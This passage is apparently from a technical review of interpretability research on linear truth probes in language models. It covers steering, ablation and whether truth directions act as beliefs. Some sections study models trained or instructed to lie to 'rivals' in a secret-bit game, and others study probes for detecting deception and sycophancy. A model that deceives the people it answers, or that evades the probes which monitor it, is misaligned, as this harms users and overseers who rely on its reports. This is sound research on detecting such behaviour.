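Sentiment was an exception to the pattern of weak steering. The best sentiment classifiers had 0.99 to 1.11 times the steering effect of $d$. Sadeghi and Becker also used one set of reviews to choose a direction between the best classifier and $d$, and on another set it steered 27% to 56% more strongly than $d$.

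Much of this exception seems to come from a mismatch between texts. The probe's input contained the first 120 words of a review, but the steering prompt contained only the first 24, followed by the closing phrase. When the directions were computed from the steering prompts themselves, the one at $\lambda = \tau$ had only 22% to 54% of the effect of $d$, down from 76% to 100%. The advantage of the in-between direction disappeared in LLaMA and Gemma and shrank to 31% in Qwen. But the new texts were also much shorter, so the experiment can't separate the effect of length from the effect of matching.

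Matching the texts for truthfulness produced a new exception. In Gemma, the direction at $\lambda = \tau$ now steered 1.30 times as strongly as $d$, because its effect fell only from about 0.36 to 0.25, while the effect of $d$ fell from 0.56 to 0.19. The best steering directions were still closer to $d$ than the best classifiers were.

For a third concept, answering "I don't know", the two kinds of direction differed only slightly in their effect. Sadeghi and Becker tested this on 4,000 trivia questions. Among questions that a model had answered wrongly and inconsistently, steering along $d$ raised the share of "I don't know" answers by 44 percentage points in LLaMA, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. The classifier directions raised it by 32, 28 and 18. These classifiers had a larger $\lambda$ than the ones for truthfulness, so they were probably closer to $d$. A classifier's weights can therefore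 be a good steering direction, but high accuracy alone doesn't guarantee that they are.

### How much of a push reaches the output

A push can also fail because the later layers barely respond to it. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, split the effect of a small push $v$ into three factors. Let $p$ be the model's probabilities for the next token, let $c$ be 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for the rest, and let $J$ be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the tokens' scores. The concept's total probability then rises by approximately

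$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(c)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(c, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations and the correlation weight each token by its probability.

- **Capacity**, $\sigma_p(Jv)$, is how much the push changes the output at all.
- **Responsiveness**, $\sigma_p(c)$, is how much room the context leaves for the concept. If its tokens have total probability $q$, this factor is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, which is 0.50 when $q$ is 0.5 but only 0.10 when $q$ is 0.01.
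- **Alignment**, the correlation, is how far the change favours the concept's tokens over others.

Shafran and Geva measured these factors in four models for 50 concepts, such as expressions of trust and geographic locations. Only a few dozen directions, about 1% of the dimensions, accounted for most of the output's sensitivity in a given context. Differences in means had 26.4% more capacity than linear probes. Part of a typical probe's weight therefore lies along directions that have little effect on the output. This weakens steering separately from the probe's angle to $d$.

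Fitting new probes within the 128 directions of highest capacity removed much of that weight. The median steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency, rose by 17% in Llama, 23% in Mistral, 57% in Qwen and 118% in Gemma, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. The ordinary probes' weak steering was therefore partly avoidable.

The effect of a push also depended on its position in the prompt. In "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", they pushed along a direction for "green" and estimated the effect on the probability that the next word would be "green". The last position had more than three times the capacity of the earlier ones, but its alignment was only 0.14, compared with 0.88 at the word "green". Pushing at "green" had 3.2 times the effect of pushing at the last position. Across 16,000 passages of web text, low capacity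 reduced the effect of steering by 84%, low responsiveness reduced it by 95%, and low alignment could make the model express the concept less.

Shafran and Geva identified each concept by the words that express it. No particular words express a statement's truth unless the prompt asks for a verdict, so it is unclear how well their figures apply to truth directions. Their results still suggest that a steering test at one position in one kind of prompt could miss a direction that the model uses elsewhere.

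### Deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) looked for the same conflict in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They studied deception, sycophancy and "high stakes", meaning situations where a response could have serious consequences. They compared difference in means with logistic regression and tried several ways of combining activations across a text's tokens. To test steering, they shifted the activations over a transcript and asked the model whether the transcript showed the behaviour. The NIE measured how far the model's answer moved from NO towards YES.

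On unfamiliar high-stakes conversations, logistic regression classified best, with an AUROC of 0.774 against 0.737 for difference in means. But difference in means had a much larger effect when used for steering, with an NIE of 1.34 against 0.32 at the highest strength. The pattern was the same for deception but reversed for sycophancy, where a difference in means taken at the last token classified best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and a version of logistic regression that learns which tokens matter steered best.

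The reversal may come from the data. The sycophantic and honest replies differed mainly in their last word, so a difference in means averaged over the whole reply mixes the relevant token with many irrelevant ones. Bajwa and Poesio steered with that averaged direction and never with the last-token one. They also used Marks and Tegmark's scaling and chose which layers to steer based on how well difference in means worked there. Both choices favour difference in means, so their steering comparison is weaker evidence than Sadeghi and Becker's.

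They also found that steering often changed the model's verdict on a transcript but hardly changed the text the model wrote itself. In the high-stakes test, another language model rated the model's own replies on a ten-point scale, and the push with an NIE of 1.34 raised that rating only from 1.67 to 2.38. How well a direction does in a steering test can therefore depend on which kind of output is measured.

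### Interpreting a failed steering test

The two-number example shows that a model can use what a probe reads and still respond only weakly to a push along the probed direction. A model with the readout $(1, 0.9)$ uses a noisy estimate of truth. The best classifier detects truth with an AUROC of 0.95, but a push along the classifier's weights has only a tenth of the largest possible effect.

A model may still use a feature even if steering with a classifier's weight vector fails. If Marks and Tegmark had steered LLaMA-2-13B only with the direction that logistic regression found on number comparisons, they might have concluded that the model made almost no use of truth.

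A fairer test would push along the probe's activation pattern, $S_x w$, at several positions and with a matched side effect. The case against the feature is stronger if this also fails, but we learn little about the particular probe if it succeeds, because the best classifier's pattern is $d$, which anyone can compute from the labelled statements without fitting a probe. This pattern also includes every feature that differs on average between the true and false statements, such as how probable the text is.

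A direction chosen for its steering effect can be a poor classifier. In one of Sadeghi and Becker's cases, $d$ had an AUROC of just 0.60 on activations where the best classifier reached at least 0.96. A monitor that used $d$ there would do little better than guessing. Someone who wants both to detect a feature and to change it may need the classifier's weights for detection and the difference in means for steering.

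## Ablation experiments and the reading of null results

Steering tests whether a direction is sufficient to change a model's answers, while ablation tests whether it is necessary. A direction can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a model stores a statement's truth value along two directions and answers TRUE if either one is high. Steering along one direction is enough to change FALSE to TRUE, but ablating one doesn't change the answer because the other is still there. If the model answers TRUE only when both are high, ablating either one stops it from answering TRUE, while steering along one alone may have no effect.

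Researchers can score an ablation by fitting a new probe to the altered activations or by watching whether the model's answers change. Each score is hard to interpret without the other:

| | Answers change | Answers stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| New probe fails | The model may need the information | The model probably doesn't need the information at that point |
| New probe succeeds | The ablation removed part of the information, or something else | No conclusion |

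### Removing a CCS direction

In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, Fabien Roger ablated directions in UnifiedQA and measured the effect with new probes rather than the model's answers. A CCS probe fitted on all the datasets together was 92% accurate, and after Roger removed its direction, a new CCS probe was still 91% accurate. Repeating this step produced the 20 accurate probes that Roger and Burns disagreed about. But when Roger removed the difference in means instead, the accuracy of both CCS and logistic regression fell to about 50%.

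The geometry of the previous section explains the contrast. In the two-number example there, the difference in means was $(1, 0)$ and the best classifier was $(1, -0.9)$, with an AUROC of 0.95. Removing the classifier's direction leaves the direction $(0.9, 1)$, along which true statements still score higher on average, so a new probe reaches an AUROC of 0.63. Removing the difference in means leaves only the second number, and the AUROC is 0.5. In general, if $\delta$ is the difference in means and $u$ is $\delta$ scaled to length one, ablation along $u$ changes the difference to

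$$\delta - (\delta \cdot u)\,u = 0$$

True and false statements then have the same average score under every linear probe, and logistic regression can't improve on a constant guess for those statements. Ablating a direction at an angle $\varphi$ to $\delta$ leaves a fraction $\sin\varphi$ of the difference. Sadeghi and Becker found angles of 63 to 76 degrees for classifiers in other models, which would leave 89% to 97% of the difference.

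Burns had hoped that a few bits of extra information would be enough to pick out the probe that matches a model's beliefs. But, as Roger pointed out, combinations of the 20 directions often make good probes too, and choosing which of the 20 to include already takes 20 bits, because there are about a million possible combinations.

Burns replied that two well-separated clusters in a high-dimensional space can have many separating planes between them, so the 20 probes could all express one feature. Burns took the success of the mean-difference ablation as a sign that they did. The ablation's success doesn't quite show this, because equalising the averages makes linear probes fail however many features differ between true and false statements. Burns thought that even probes fitted with labels were probably the wrong tool for ablation, and that CCS was a worse one. Burns suggested sorting the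 statements with CCS and then taking the difference in means between the two groups, which would still require no labels.

### Unchanged answers and an incomplete ablation

An experiment with Jayabahu's secret-bit game shows why an ablation should be checked with a new probe. Jayabahu removed the direction of the probe fitted on both ally and rival trials from the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, and the model still answered allies truthfully. But a new probe still had an AUROC of 1.000 after the ablation, and Jayabahu had decided beforehand to count the ablation as successful only if that value fell to 0.600 or below. The truthful answers therefore don't show that the bit's representation is unused.

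Removing more directions, found by fitting one classifier after another, didn't settle the matter:

| Directions removed | New probe's AUROC, layer 24 | New probe's AUROC, layer 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.939 | 0.600 |
| 4 | 0.913 | 0.591 |
| 8 | 0.997 | 0.608 |

The model answered allies truthfully at least 99.8% of the time throughout. Two of the ablations at layer 32 just met the limit of 0.600, but that limit was generous, since probes fitted to shuffled labels rarely scored above about 0.58. Probes still scored higher than that after every ablation, so Jayabahu drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the bit. The difference in means would have been a natural direction to remove next, since removing it had made Roger's probes fail in one step.

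The number of examples also matters. Activations in this model have 3,584 entries, and a classifier trained on fewer examples than that can separate the examples along many different directions. When Jayabahu used too few examples to find the two directions at layer 32, a new probe scored 0.727 after the ablation, compared with 0.600 when Jayabahu used 4,000 examples.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) turns this check into a general rule. It argues that removing a single probe direction can't show whether a model needs the information the probe read, because that information is still there. When a larger subspace was erased, none of the linear probes tested could recover the information, and the models turned out to depend on it. In every pretrained model, the best layer for reading a feature was different from the layer where deleting the probe's direction did the most damage. The check requires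 one extra probe fit, and Elazar and colleagues had already met this standard in their work on grammar.

### Erasing correctness from the activations

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) used three kinds of intervention to study how 11 models represent the correctness of answers to TruthfulQA questions. They successfully erased the information about correctness, but they scored the erasure with probes.

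For the erasure, they searched for the projection that most impairs linear classifiers. In five models, the AUROC of a probe fell to between 0.48 and 0.51. They conclude that the erased direction is necessary for detection, which is right but follows almost directly from the method, since the projection was chosen to have this effect. The result doesn't show that the models need the direction to answer correctly.

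Steering did affect the models' answers. Cho and colleagues added the probe's weight vector to every activation at one layer of Qwen2-7B while it answered 617 held-out questions. The model's error rate was 56% without steering, 52% with the strongest push towards "correct" and 61% with the strongest push the other way, a range of 9.1 percentage points. Steering along a random direction, or along one at right angles to the probe's, changed the error rate by less than one point. Across six models, the range varied from 2.8 to 10.0 points. These effects are modest for a probe with an AUROC of 0.94, but the controls make it hard to attribute them to general disturbance.

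The third intervention searched for the smallest useful subspace. It learned $k$ directions such that swapping the activations' components along them, between a correct answer and an incorrect one, reverses the predicted correctness. The best $k$ was between one and five in the five models tested. Cho and colleagues point out that only this search limits the number of dimensions involved. Removing one direction can be enough to hide a yes-no label from linear probes even if the model spreads the concept over eight. All three tests used the same kind of question as the probe's training data, so they don't show whether the direction would have the same effect on other topics.

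### A null result with an unclear prediction

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* seems to offer the clearest case of an accurate probe with no causal role. The study gave Minerva-7B, a model trained mainly on Italian and English, questions with a false assumption, such as how many inhabitants London, the capital of France, has. Minerva accepted 18 of 25 falsehoods when the question assumed them, but only one to four when the prompt asserted them and then asked for the truth.

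In 25 cases across all the wordings, the model gave a false answer even though the correct word was among the ten that a relative of the logit lens ranked highest in layers 19 to 29. The researchers ablated several directions in those layers, at every token, and let the model answer again:

| Direction removed | Answers changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| The false word | 22 of 25 | 11 |
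| The true word | 12 of 25 | 0 |
| A random direction | 7 of 25 | 0 |
| An unrelated word | 3 of 25 | 0 |
| The truth probe | 3 of 25 | 0 |

Two human annotators judged the answers for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. Removing the false word also made three answers worse. The controls show that the 11 corrections didn't come from disturbance alone, since removing the true word changed many answers but corrected none.

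The probe's failure is much harder to interpret. The probe reached 77% accuracy at layer 10, but the ablation took place in layers where probes were only about 61% accurate. The probe's direction also separated true assumptions from false ones across many facts, whereas the false word's direction was specific to one fact. If Minerva used the probe's direction to detect false assumptions, removing it should make the model accept more falsehoods rather than correct them. A better test would ablate the direction on questions where the model had rejected the falsehood and count how often it stopped doing so.

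The study ran this kind of check for words by removing the true word's direction on 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly. Afterward, 99 of the answers no longer contained the truth. The model still produced sentences of the right form, but it called the painter of the Mona Lisa "an Italian artist named Italian painter". Removing a word's direction therefore stops the model from producing that word. The 11 corrections may have happened the same way, if the false name was blocked and the true one was the next most likely. That is a causal effect on word choice, and it needn't involve a representation of truth.

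### Measuring completeness and selectivity

Removal can be partial, and it can damage other features. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* measures both problems with validation probes, which the researchers fit on separate data from the probes that guide the intervention. Completeness compares the validation probe's output after the intervention with the ideal output. If the aim is to remove a feature with two possible values, the ideal is 50% for each, and

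$$C = 1 - 2\,\lvert p - 0.5 \rvert$$

where $p$ is the probability the validation probe gives to one of the values. If it still gives 83% to the original value, completeness is only 0.34. Selectivity is one minus the change in the validation probe's output for a different feature, scaled so that the largest possible change gives zero.

The test case was grammar in BERT. In "The boy with the keys [blank] the door", the verb should agree with "boy" and not with "keys". The researchers changed the representation of the subject's number and checked whether the number of the nearer noun stayed intact. These are the results for the final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

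| Method | What it does | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Pushes activations to the other side of linear classifiers | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Changes activations to fool a nonlinear probe | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Removes the directions of successive linear classifiers | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removes the directions that linear classifiers most need | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

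For each method, making the intervention stronger eventually made it less selective. The two ablation methods, INLP and RLACE, preserved the other feature best but never came close to removing the target feature completely. Jayabahu's repeated ablations used INLP, and Cho and colleagues used RLACE. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but reverses the feature instead of removing it, and its effect was far more complete. It was the most reliable method in BERT's last three layers, but nonlinear methods did better in the first nine.

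Part of the gap may come from the measurement. The validation probes were trained on ordinary activations, and no English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural. An ablated activation is therefore unlike anything in their training data, and their output may not be a good guide to what information is left. Likewise, if the model's answers change after an ablation, the reason may be that its later layers received a kind of input that never occurred in training. Reversing a feature avoids some of this problem, since "boys" could have appeared in place of "boy".

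A more selective ablation removes only part of what a probe reads. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, split a truth probe's direction into features using a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly the model's behaviour responded to small changes in them. They then ablated features that ranked highly on both measures, features that mattered only to the probe, and random features, and checked that the model's text stayed coherent. Alignment with the probe's weights was not enough to identify the features the model used. Accounting for how the features varied in the data identified many more of them, as expected given that a classifier's weights differ from its activation pattern.

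### Compensation by later layers

Even a complete ablation may have little effect if other parts of the model compensate. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers while a model recalled facts and found that another layer often compensated, which researchers call self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that self-repair also occurs after ablating individual attention heads, in several models and on ordinary text. The compensation was imperfect and varied a lot from head to head, so it would usually reduce an ablation's effect without hiding it entirely.

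The term suggests that the model reacts to damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly doesn't. They studied four models that judged factual statements, and varied the strength $\lambda$ of the signal from an important component. The response of a later unit $r$ followed a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Here $\text{own}_r$ is what the unit contributes without the signal, and $\gamma_r$ is how strongly it responds to the signal. The rule held for 68 of the 81 later directions examined. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit always counteracts the signal.

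Suppose a component adds 10 points to the score for TRUE, and a counterweight with $\gamma_r = -0.6$ subtracts 6, for a net gain of 4. Ablating the component removes the 10 points and also the counterweight's −6, which depends on them. The score drops by only 4, as if something had repaired the other 6. On this account, ablation and steering are different settings of the same $\lambda$, and the counterweight weakens the effect of both. Either intervention can therefore have a small effect on the answer even when the component's direct contribution is large.

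Intervening early in the network may produce something closer to real restoration. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models long strings of letters produced by a random process with hidden states. They used linear probes to read the probability of each hidden state from the activations, and steered the activations towards different probabilities. Steering after roughly the first third of the layers changed the predictions that probes could read in later layers. When they steered earlier, the new predictions appeared but then reverted to the original ones. The Gemma models were an exception. The original predictions probably returned because the letters were still available at earlier positions, so later layers could recompute the probabilities. A model that has just read a statement could recompute its truth value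 in the same way.

### Too small a dose, or the wrong layer

The first steering tests in Jayabahu's game detected no effect at doses of up to 8.6% of an activation's typical length. Steering the reward-trained Gemma model along the direction of the probe fitted on both kinds of trial produced no truthful answers in 1,000 rival trials. The true rate is therefore below 0.3% with 95% confidence, because a rate of 0.3% would produce at least one truthful answer in 95% of such experiments. But the model never told rivals the truth without steering either, so the test could detect only an increase. A version of Gemma that was only instructed to deceive was truthful about 20% of the time, so its rate could have risen or fallen. Under steering, it stayed between 21.4% and 22.6%.

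Jayabahu then raised the doses to as much as 1.37 times the typical length. At layer 32 of the instructed model, on rival trials where the bit was 1, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% when pushed along the better probe's direction. It ranged from 16% to 93% when pushed along the direction of the probe fitted only on ally trials, which was worse at detecting truth on rival trials. When the bit was 0, pushing along the better probe's direction had no effect at any dose. Because every trial received the same push, these results can't distinguish a change in the represented bit from a general bias towards answering "1".

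The reward-trained Gemma model still hardly responded to the larger doses. In a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, the better probe's direction had no effect at 1.09 times the typical length, but at 2.18 times it made 57% of the answers truthful when the bit was 1. A researcher who stopped at the lower dose would have reported a null result. Doses this large are also a problem, because they replace much of the activation's content.

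The layer mattered as much as the dose. Jayabahu repeated the comparison at five depths in the instructed Gemma model, which has 42 layers:

| Layer | Cosine between the two probes' directions | Effect on answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | Much the same for both |
| 16 | 0.986 | Much the same for both |
| 24 | 0.773 | Both control the answer at high doses; the ally-trial direction needs less |
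| 32 | 0.603 | Large for the ally-trial direction, small for the other |
| 40 | 0.540 | Almost none for either |

Testing steering only at layer 40 would suggest that neither direction matters, while testing it only at layer 24 would suggest that both do. The model may have already computed its answer by layer 40, although the experiment doesn't establish this.

In the Gemma and Qwen models that always lied to rivals, copying a whole middle-layer activation from an ally trial into the matching rival trial changed the answer in at least 95% of cases. These models therefore use something at that position. But the copied activation also encodes that the speaker is an ally, which would be enough on its own to change the answer.

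## Tests of whether a truth direction plays the part of a belief

An intervention can change a model's answer without changing anything like a belief, as copying activations may have done in Jayabahu's game. A stricter test is whether the answer changes as it would if a belief had changed. Applying this test requires an account of what beliefs do.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), the two philosophers whose probes failed on negated sentences, proposed a test in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*. They look for an internal mechanism that marks a sentence as true or false and that the model uses, along with other information, to work out its output. Their four criteria are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether any language model has one that meets them well. *Interpretability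 Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes the general approach, which is to list what a belief does, look for an internal state that does those things, and attribute a belief to the model if there is one. The quality of the list limits how reliable that conclusion can be.

### The four criteria

**Accuracy** requires the probe to be mostly right about statements on which the model should have true beliefs, since such beliefs ought to help explain why the model performs well. Herrmann and Levinstein considered asking only for reasonable beliefs, because someone who controlled a model's training data could mislead it completely. They chose accuracy because it is much easier to test, but researchers can test it only on settled questions, where truth coincides with properties like "true and easy to verify online".

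**Coherence** requires the probe's outputs to be consistent with one another. A probe that gives "Paris is in France" a high probability should give "Paris is not in France" a low one, and it should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" like "the dog is to the left of the cup". Its outputs should also be consistent for combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". Researchers can test this without knowing the answers. For example, the probabilities that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should sum to one. But many other properties are coherent too, such as truth in some other possible world, which Herrmann and Levinstein mention. A probe that tracked what is true in a complete, consistent fiction would pass the test even if almost everything in the fiction were false.

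**Uniformity** requires that the same method of reading the representation work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein include it for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth in one way for cities and another for numbers might have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them on a new topic. The standard could shift as methods improve. For example, a representation that appeared at different layers could still count as uniform if a theory predicted which layer to read for each kind of sentence. Uniformity alone is weak evidence of belief, because a direction for grammatical tense could be just as uniform.

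**Use** requires the model to rely on the representation in a way appropriate for belief. This criterion is especially important because a property like "what most Westerners believe" could do well on the other three.

### Honest and deceiving models

Experimenters can fairly easily test whether a model uses its representation of grammar. After the word "People", a model will probably predict "are". If an experimenter changes the model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the model should predict "is" instead.

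It is harder to say what should happen when someone changes a belief, because true beliefs can help a model either tell the truth or deceive, and honest and deceiving models behave quite differently. Herrmann and Levinstein conclude that testing whether a model uses a truth direction as a belief requires a broader understanding of what the model is doing, which nobody has yet.

A simple case shows how this affects a steering test. Let $b$ be +1 if a model represents a statement as true and −1 if it represents it as false. Let $g$ be +1 if the model is honest and −1 if it is deceiving. Its verdict, with TRUE as +1 and FALSE as −1, is

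$$y = g \cdot b$$

Changing $b$ from −1 to +1 changes the verdict by $2g$, which is +2 for the honest model and −2 for the deceiving one. Now suppose that the push acts on the verdict itself instead. For a false statement, the results would be:

| What the push changes | Honest model | Deceiving model |
|---|---|---|
| The represented truth value | FALSE becomes TRUE | TRUE becomes FALSE |
| The verdict the model is about to give | FALSE becomes TRUE | TRUE stays TRUE |

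An experiment on honest models alone can't distinguish these two cases. An experiment that averaged over equal numbers of honest and deceptive answers would show no effect of changing the represented truth value, even though the change had reversed every answer. Testing the two groups separately solves both problems, but only if the experimenter already knows which answers are deceptive.

### The umbrella example

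Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate the use criterion with an invented case. A prompt tells the model that it is raining, that "you" are leaving the house and don't want to get wet, and that you could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model picks the umbrella because it will keep you dry. An experimenter then pushes the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model switches to the newspaper because it gives at least some protection, that is evidence of use.

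This test requires more than the TRUE and FALSE labels in Marks and Tegmark's steering tests, because the changed belief has to affect a decision about something else. Picking the newspaper is also the mistake that the changed belief would produce, whereas a model that was merely damaged might pick the apple or write nonsense.

However, a push that made the model less favourable to umbrellas in general would produce the same switch. Changing the goal to getting wet would help separate the two explanations. A model that no longer treated umbrellas as keeping people dry should then have less reason to avoid them, while a model that had become less favourable to umbrellas should avoid them even more.

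Their second example is harder to explain away. The prompt offers two similar record players, one for \$50 and one for \$75, and asks which to buy to save money. When the experimenter pushes "75 is bigger than 50" towards falsity, the model recommends the \$75 player "because it is cheaper". The choice and the stated reason both change in a way that follows from the altered fact.

Running the umbrella test would require deciding where to intervene, because the prompt doesn't contain the sentence about umbrellas. One solution is to add it to the prompt.

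### Harding's criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding had already proposed a similar list of requirements for linguistic properties, such as whether a noun is the subject of its sentence. Harding holds that for a pattern of activations to represent a property, it must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to perform its task, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property.

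Harding's information criterion corresponds to Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy criterion, and the two use criteria are similar. Herrmann and Levinstein consider Harding's misrepresentation criterion redundant for truth, since a model that can mark a sentence as true can also mistakenly mark a false one as true. Harding's list has no counterpart to their coherence and uniformity criteria.

Under Harding's criteria, a pattern counts as a representation only relative to a particular task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that this makes claims about representation less general and so less useful as explanations. It also rejects the misrepresentation criterion. Harding wants representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper argues that neither explains anything on its own.

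The objection about generality applies to belief to some extent, because people expect a belief to inform many different tasks, and the experiments so far mostly support claims about single tasks. A model could use a truth direction to label statements but ignore it in another task, such as choosing an umbrella, just as BERT's reliance on phrase boundaries depended on the task.

### Moving a premise and reading the conclusion

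Schouten and colleagues tested whether changing the represented truth of one statement changes the represented truth of another that depends on it, with both statements in the prompt. One of their questions asks when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premise is that the statement "December is during the winter for New York" is correct, and the hypothesis is that answering "June" is correct. The premise contradicts this hypothesis but would support one with "December" as the answer. Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in either sentence negates it.

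They used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and two versions of OLMo-7B, one of them tuned to follow instructions. Some of the statements came from EntailmentBank, which links school science questions to the facts that support their answers. The rest came from SNLI, which pairs descriptions of pictures with statements that they support or contradict. The intervention used Llama-2-13B and EntailmentBank:

1. Fit a truth direction on hypotheses that follow an affirmed premise.
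2. Run the model on a premise and a hypothesis, and record the probability that the probe gives to the hypothesis.
3. Run the model again, but in layers 8 to 14 push the premise towards "false". The push applies to the activations over the word "correct" and the full stop after it.
4. Read the probability of the hypothesis again, along the same direction.

Hypotheses that the premise supported became less probable, and hypotheses that it contradicted became more probable. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

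The best feature of this result is that the two kinds of hypothesis moved in opposite directions. If later activations had simply copied the push, both would have moved towards "false". The model must have combined the altered premise with its relation to the hypothesis, as expected if the push changed something like a belief.

The interventions all used vectors of the same length, but difference in means and a variant of CCS had larger effects than logistic regression. A shorter vector therefore can't explain why logistic regression had a weaker effect here, though it could in Marks and Tegmark's experiment. The angle between the logistic regression direction and the difference in means could still explain it.

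Schouten and colleagues measured the effect with a probe rather than with the model's answers, so the result concerns only how the model processes the statements, not what it goes on to say. They compared three fitted directions but no random one. They also pushed only premises that bore on the hypothesis. It would have been useful to check that pushing an irrelevant premise leaves the hypothesis where it was, as it should.

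### What the prompt asserts and what the model accepts

The push may also have changed the model's interpretation of what the prompt asserts. It was applied to the activation at the word "correct" and may have made that activation resemble one for "incorrect". Similarly, a person who reads that a premise is false may revise the conclusion for the sake of argument without changing any belief about the world.

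Schouten and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a premise could affect a hypothesis. A model might take the context at face value, so that denying a supporting premise would make the hypothesis less probable or leave it unchanged. Or it might rely on its own judgement of the premise, in which case it wouldn't matter whether the prompt called the premise correct or incorrect. They tested this in a separate experiment without steering. These are average probabilities for Llama-2-7B on EntailmentBank, with every probe reading layer 14:

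| Source of the probability | No premise | Support affirmed | Support denied | Contradiction affirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Logistic regression | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Logistic regression, fitted without premises | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| The model's own verdict | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.38 |

The probes responded strongly to what the prompt asserted. With difference in means, denying a supporting premise instead of affirming it lowered the probability of the hypothesis by 34 points, from 0.86 to 0.52, compared with about ten points in the steering experiment on the larger model. Logistic regression doesn't fully fit either account, because a supporting premise raised the probability somewhat even when the prompt called it incorrect. In the later layers of OLMo, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive to whether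 the prompt affirmed or denied the premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true.

Even the probes fitted on hypotheses alone responded to premises. No layer had a probe that both classified hypotheses better than chance and was unaffected by the context. So these directions probably don't isolate a belief that the model holds regardless of the prompt.

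### Irrelevant context

A belief shouldn't depend on irrelevant text. To test this, Schouten and colleagues replaced each premise with random characters, or with a real but unrelated premise, and divided the effect by that of the original premise. For example, if the original premise raises a probability from 0.50 to 0.80 and random characters change it by 0.15 in either direction, the error is 0.15/0.30, or 0.5.

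| Source of the probability | Error from random characters | Error from an unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Logistic regression | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Logistic regression, fitted without premises | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| The model's own verdict | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The second column may overstate the problem. EntailmentBank's unrelated premises were facts ranked as possibly relevant, so some of them might reasonably affect a belief, whereas the random characters should not.

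A result from SNLI is even harder to reconcile with belief. One logistic regression probe, trained without premises, gave supported statements an average probability of 0.67 when the prompt called the picture's description correct and 0.75 when it called the description incorrect. Neither believing the prompt nor relying on one's own judgement would make the probability higher in the second case.

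Schouten and colleagues conclude that using current truth probes to attribute beliefs to models is "unfaithful", meaning that it misdescribes how the models work. An earlier version of their paper had "belief directions" in its title, and the July 2025 version has "truth directions" instead. They don't explain the change, but it fits their conclusion.

The conclusion may be a little too strong. As they acknowledge, the fault could lie in the probes or in the model. Irrelevant text had a larger effect, relative to that of a real premise, on the model's own verdicts than on the probes. This is partly because real premises affected the verdicts so little. But a model that is easily distracted may have unstable beliefs, and an accurate probe would reflect that instability. Herrmann and Levinstein require only a degree of coherence. The experiment gives good evidence that the directions take part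 in reasoning from one statement to another, and weaker evidence about whether the model accepts either statement.

### All four criteria together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They fitted linear probes to whole activations and to the outputs of single attention heads. In large models, the probes were highly accurate, and steering along their directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as use. Coherence was only moderate. Probes trained on varied data did well on uniformity because their directions stayed consistent across subjects. The results were especially encouraging for single heads.

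Mendozza and Søgaard take this to support the view that language models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, including minimal functionalism. Functionalists identify a mental state by what it does, not what it is made of, so an internal state that did enough of what beliefs do would be a belief. The conclusion therefore depends on accepting such an account as well as on the measurements.

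Whether a truth direction plays the part of a belief depends partly on what counts as the model using it. Steering that reliably changes behaviour shows that the behaviour is sensitive to the direction, but a direction for caution or for probable text could also change behaviour reliably. Herrmann and Levinstein require the representation to work in a role appropriate for belief. For example, someone who believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, but has no umbrella, might cover their head with a newspaper but not with an apple.

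Another difficulty is that the same representation has to meet all four criteria. Ying and colleagues' general truth direction did well on uniformity but not on steering. If one direction meets the uniformity criterion and another meets the use criterion, the model may have no single state that meets both. But when a classifier's weights and the difference in means describe the same feature, they can be two ways of measuring one representation.

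### Does confidence drive a decision?

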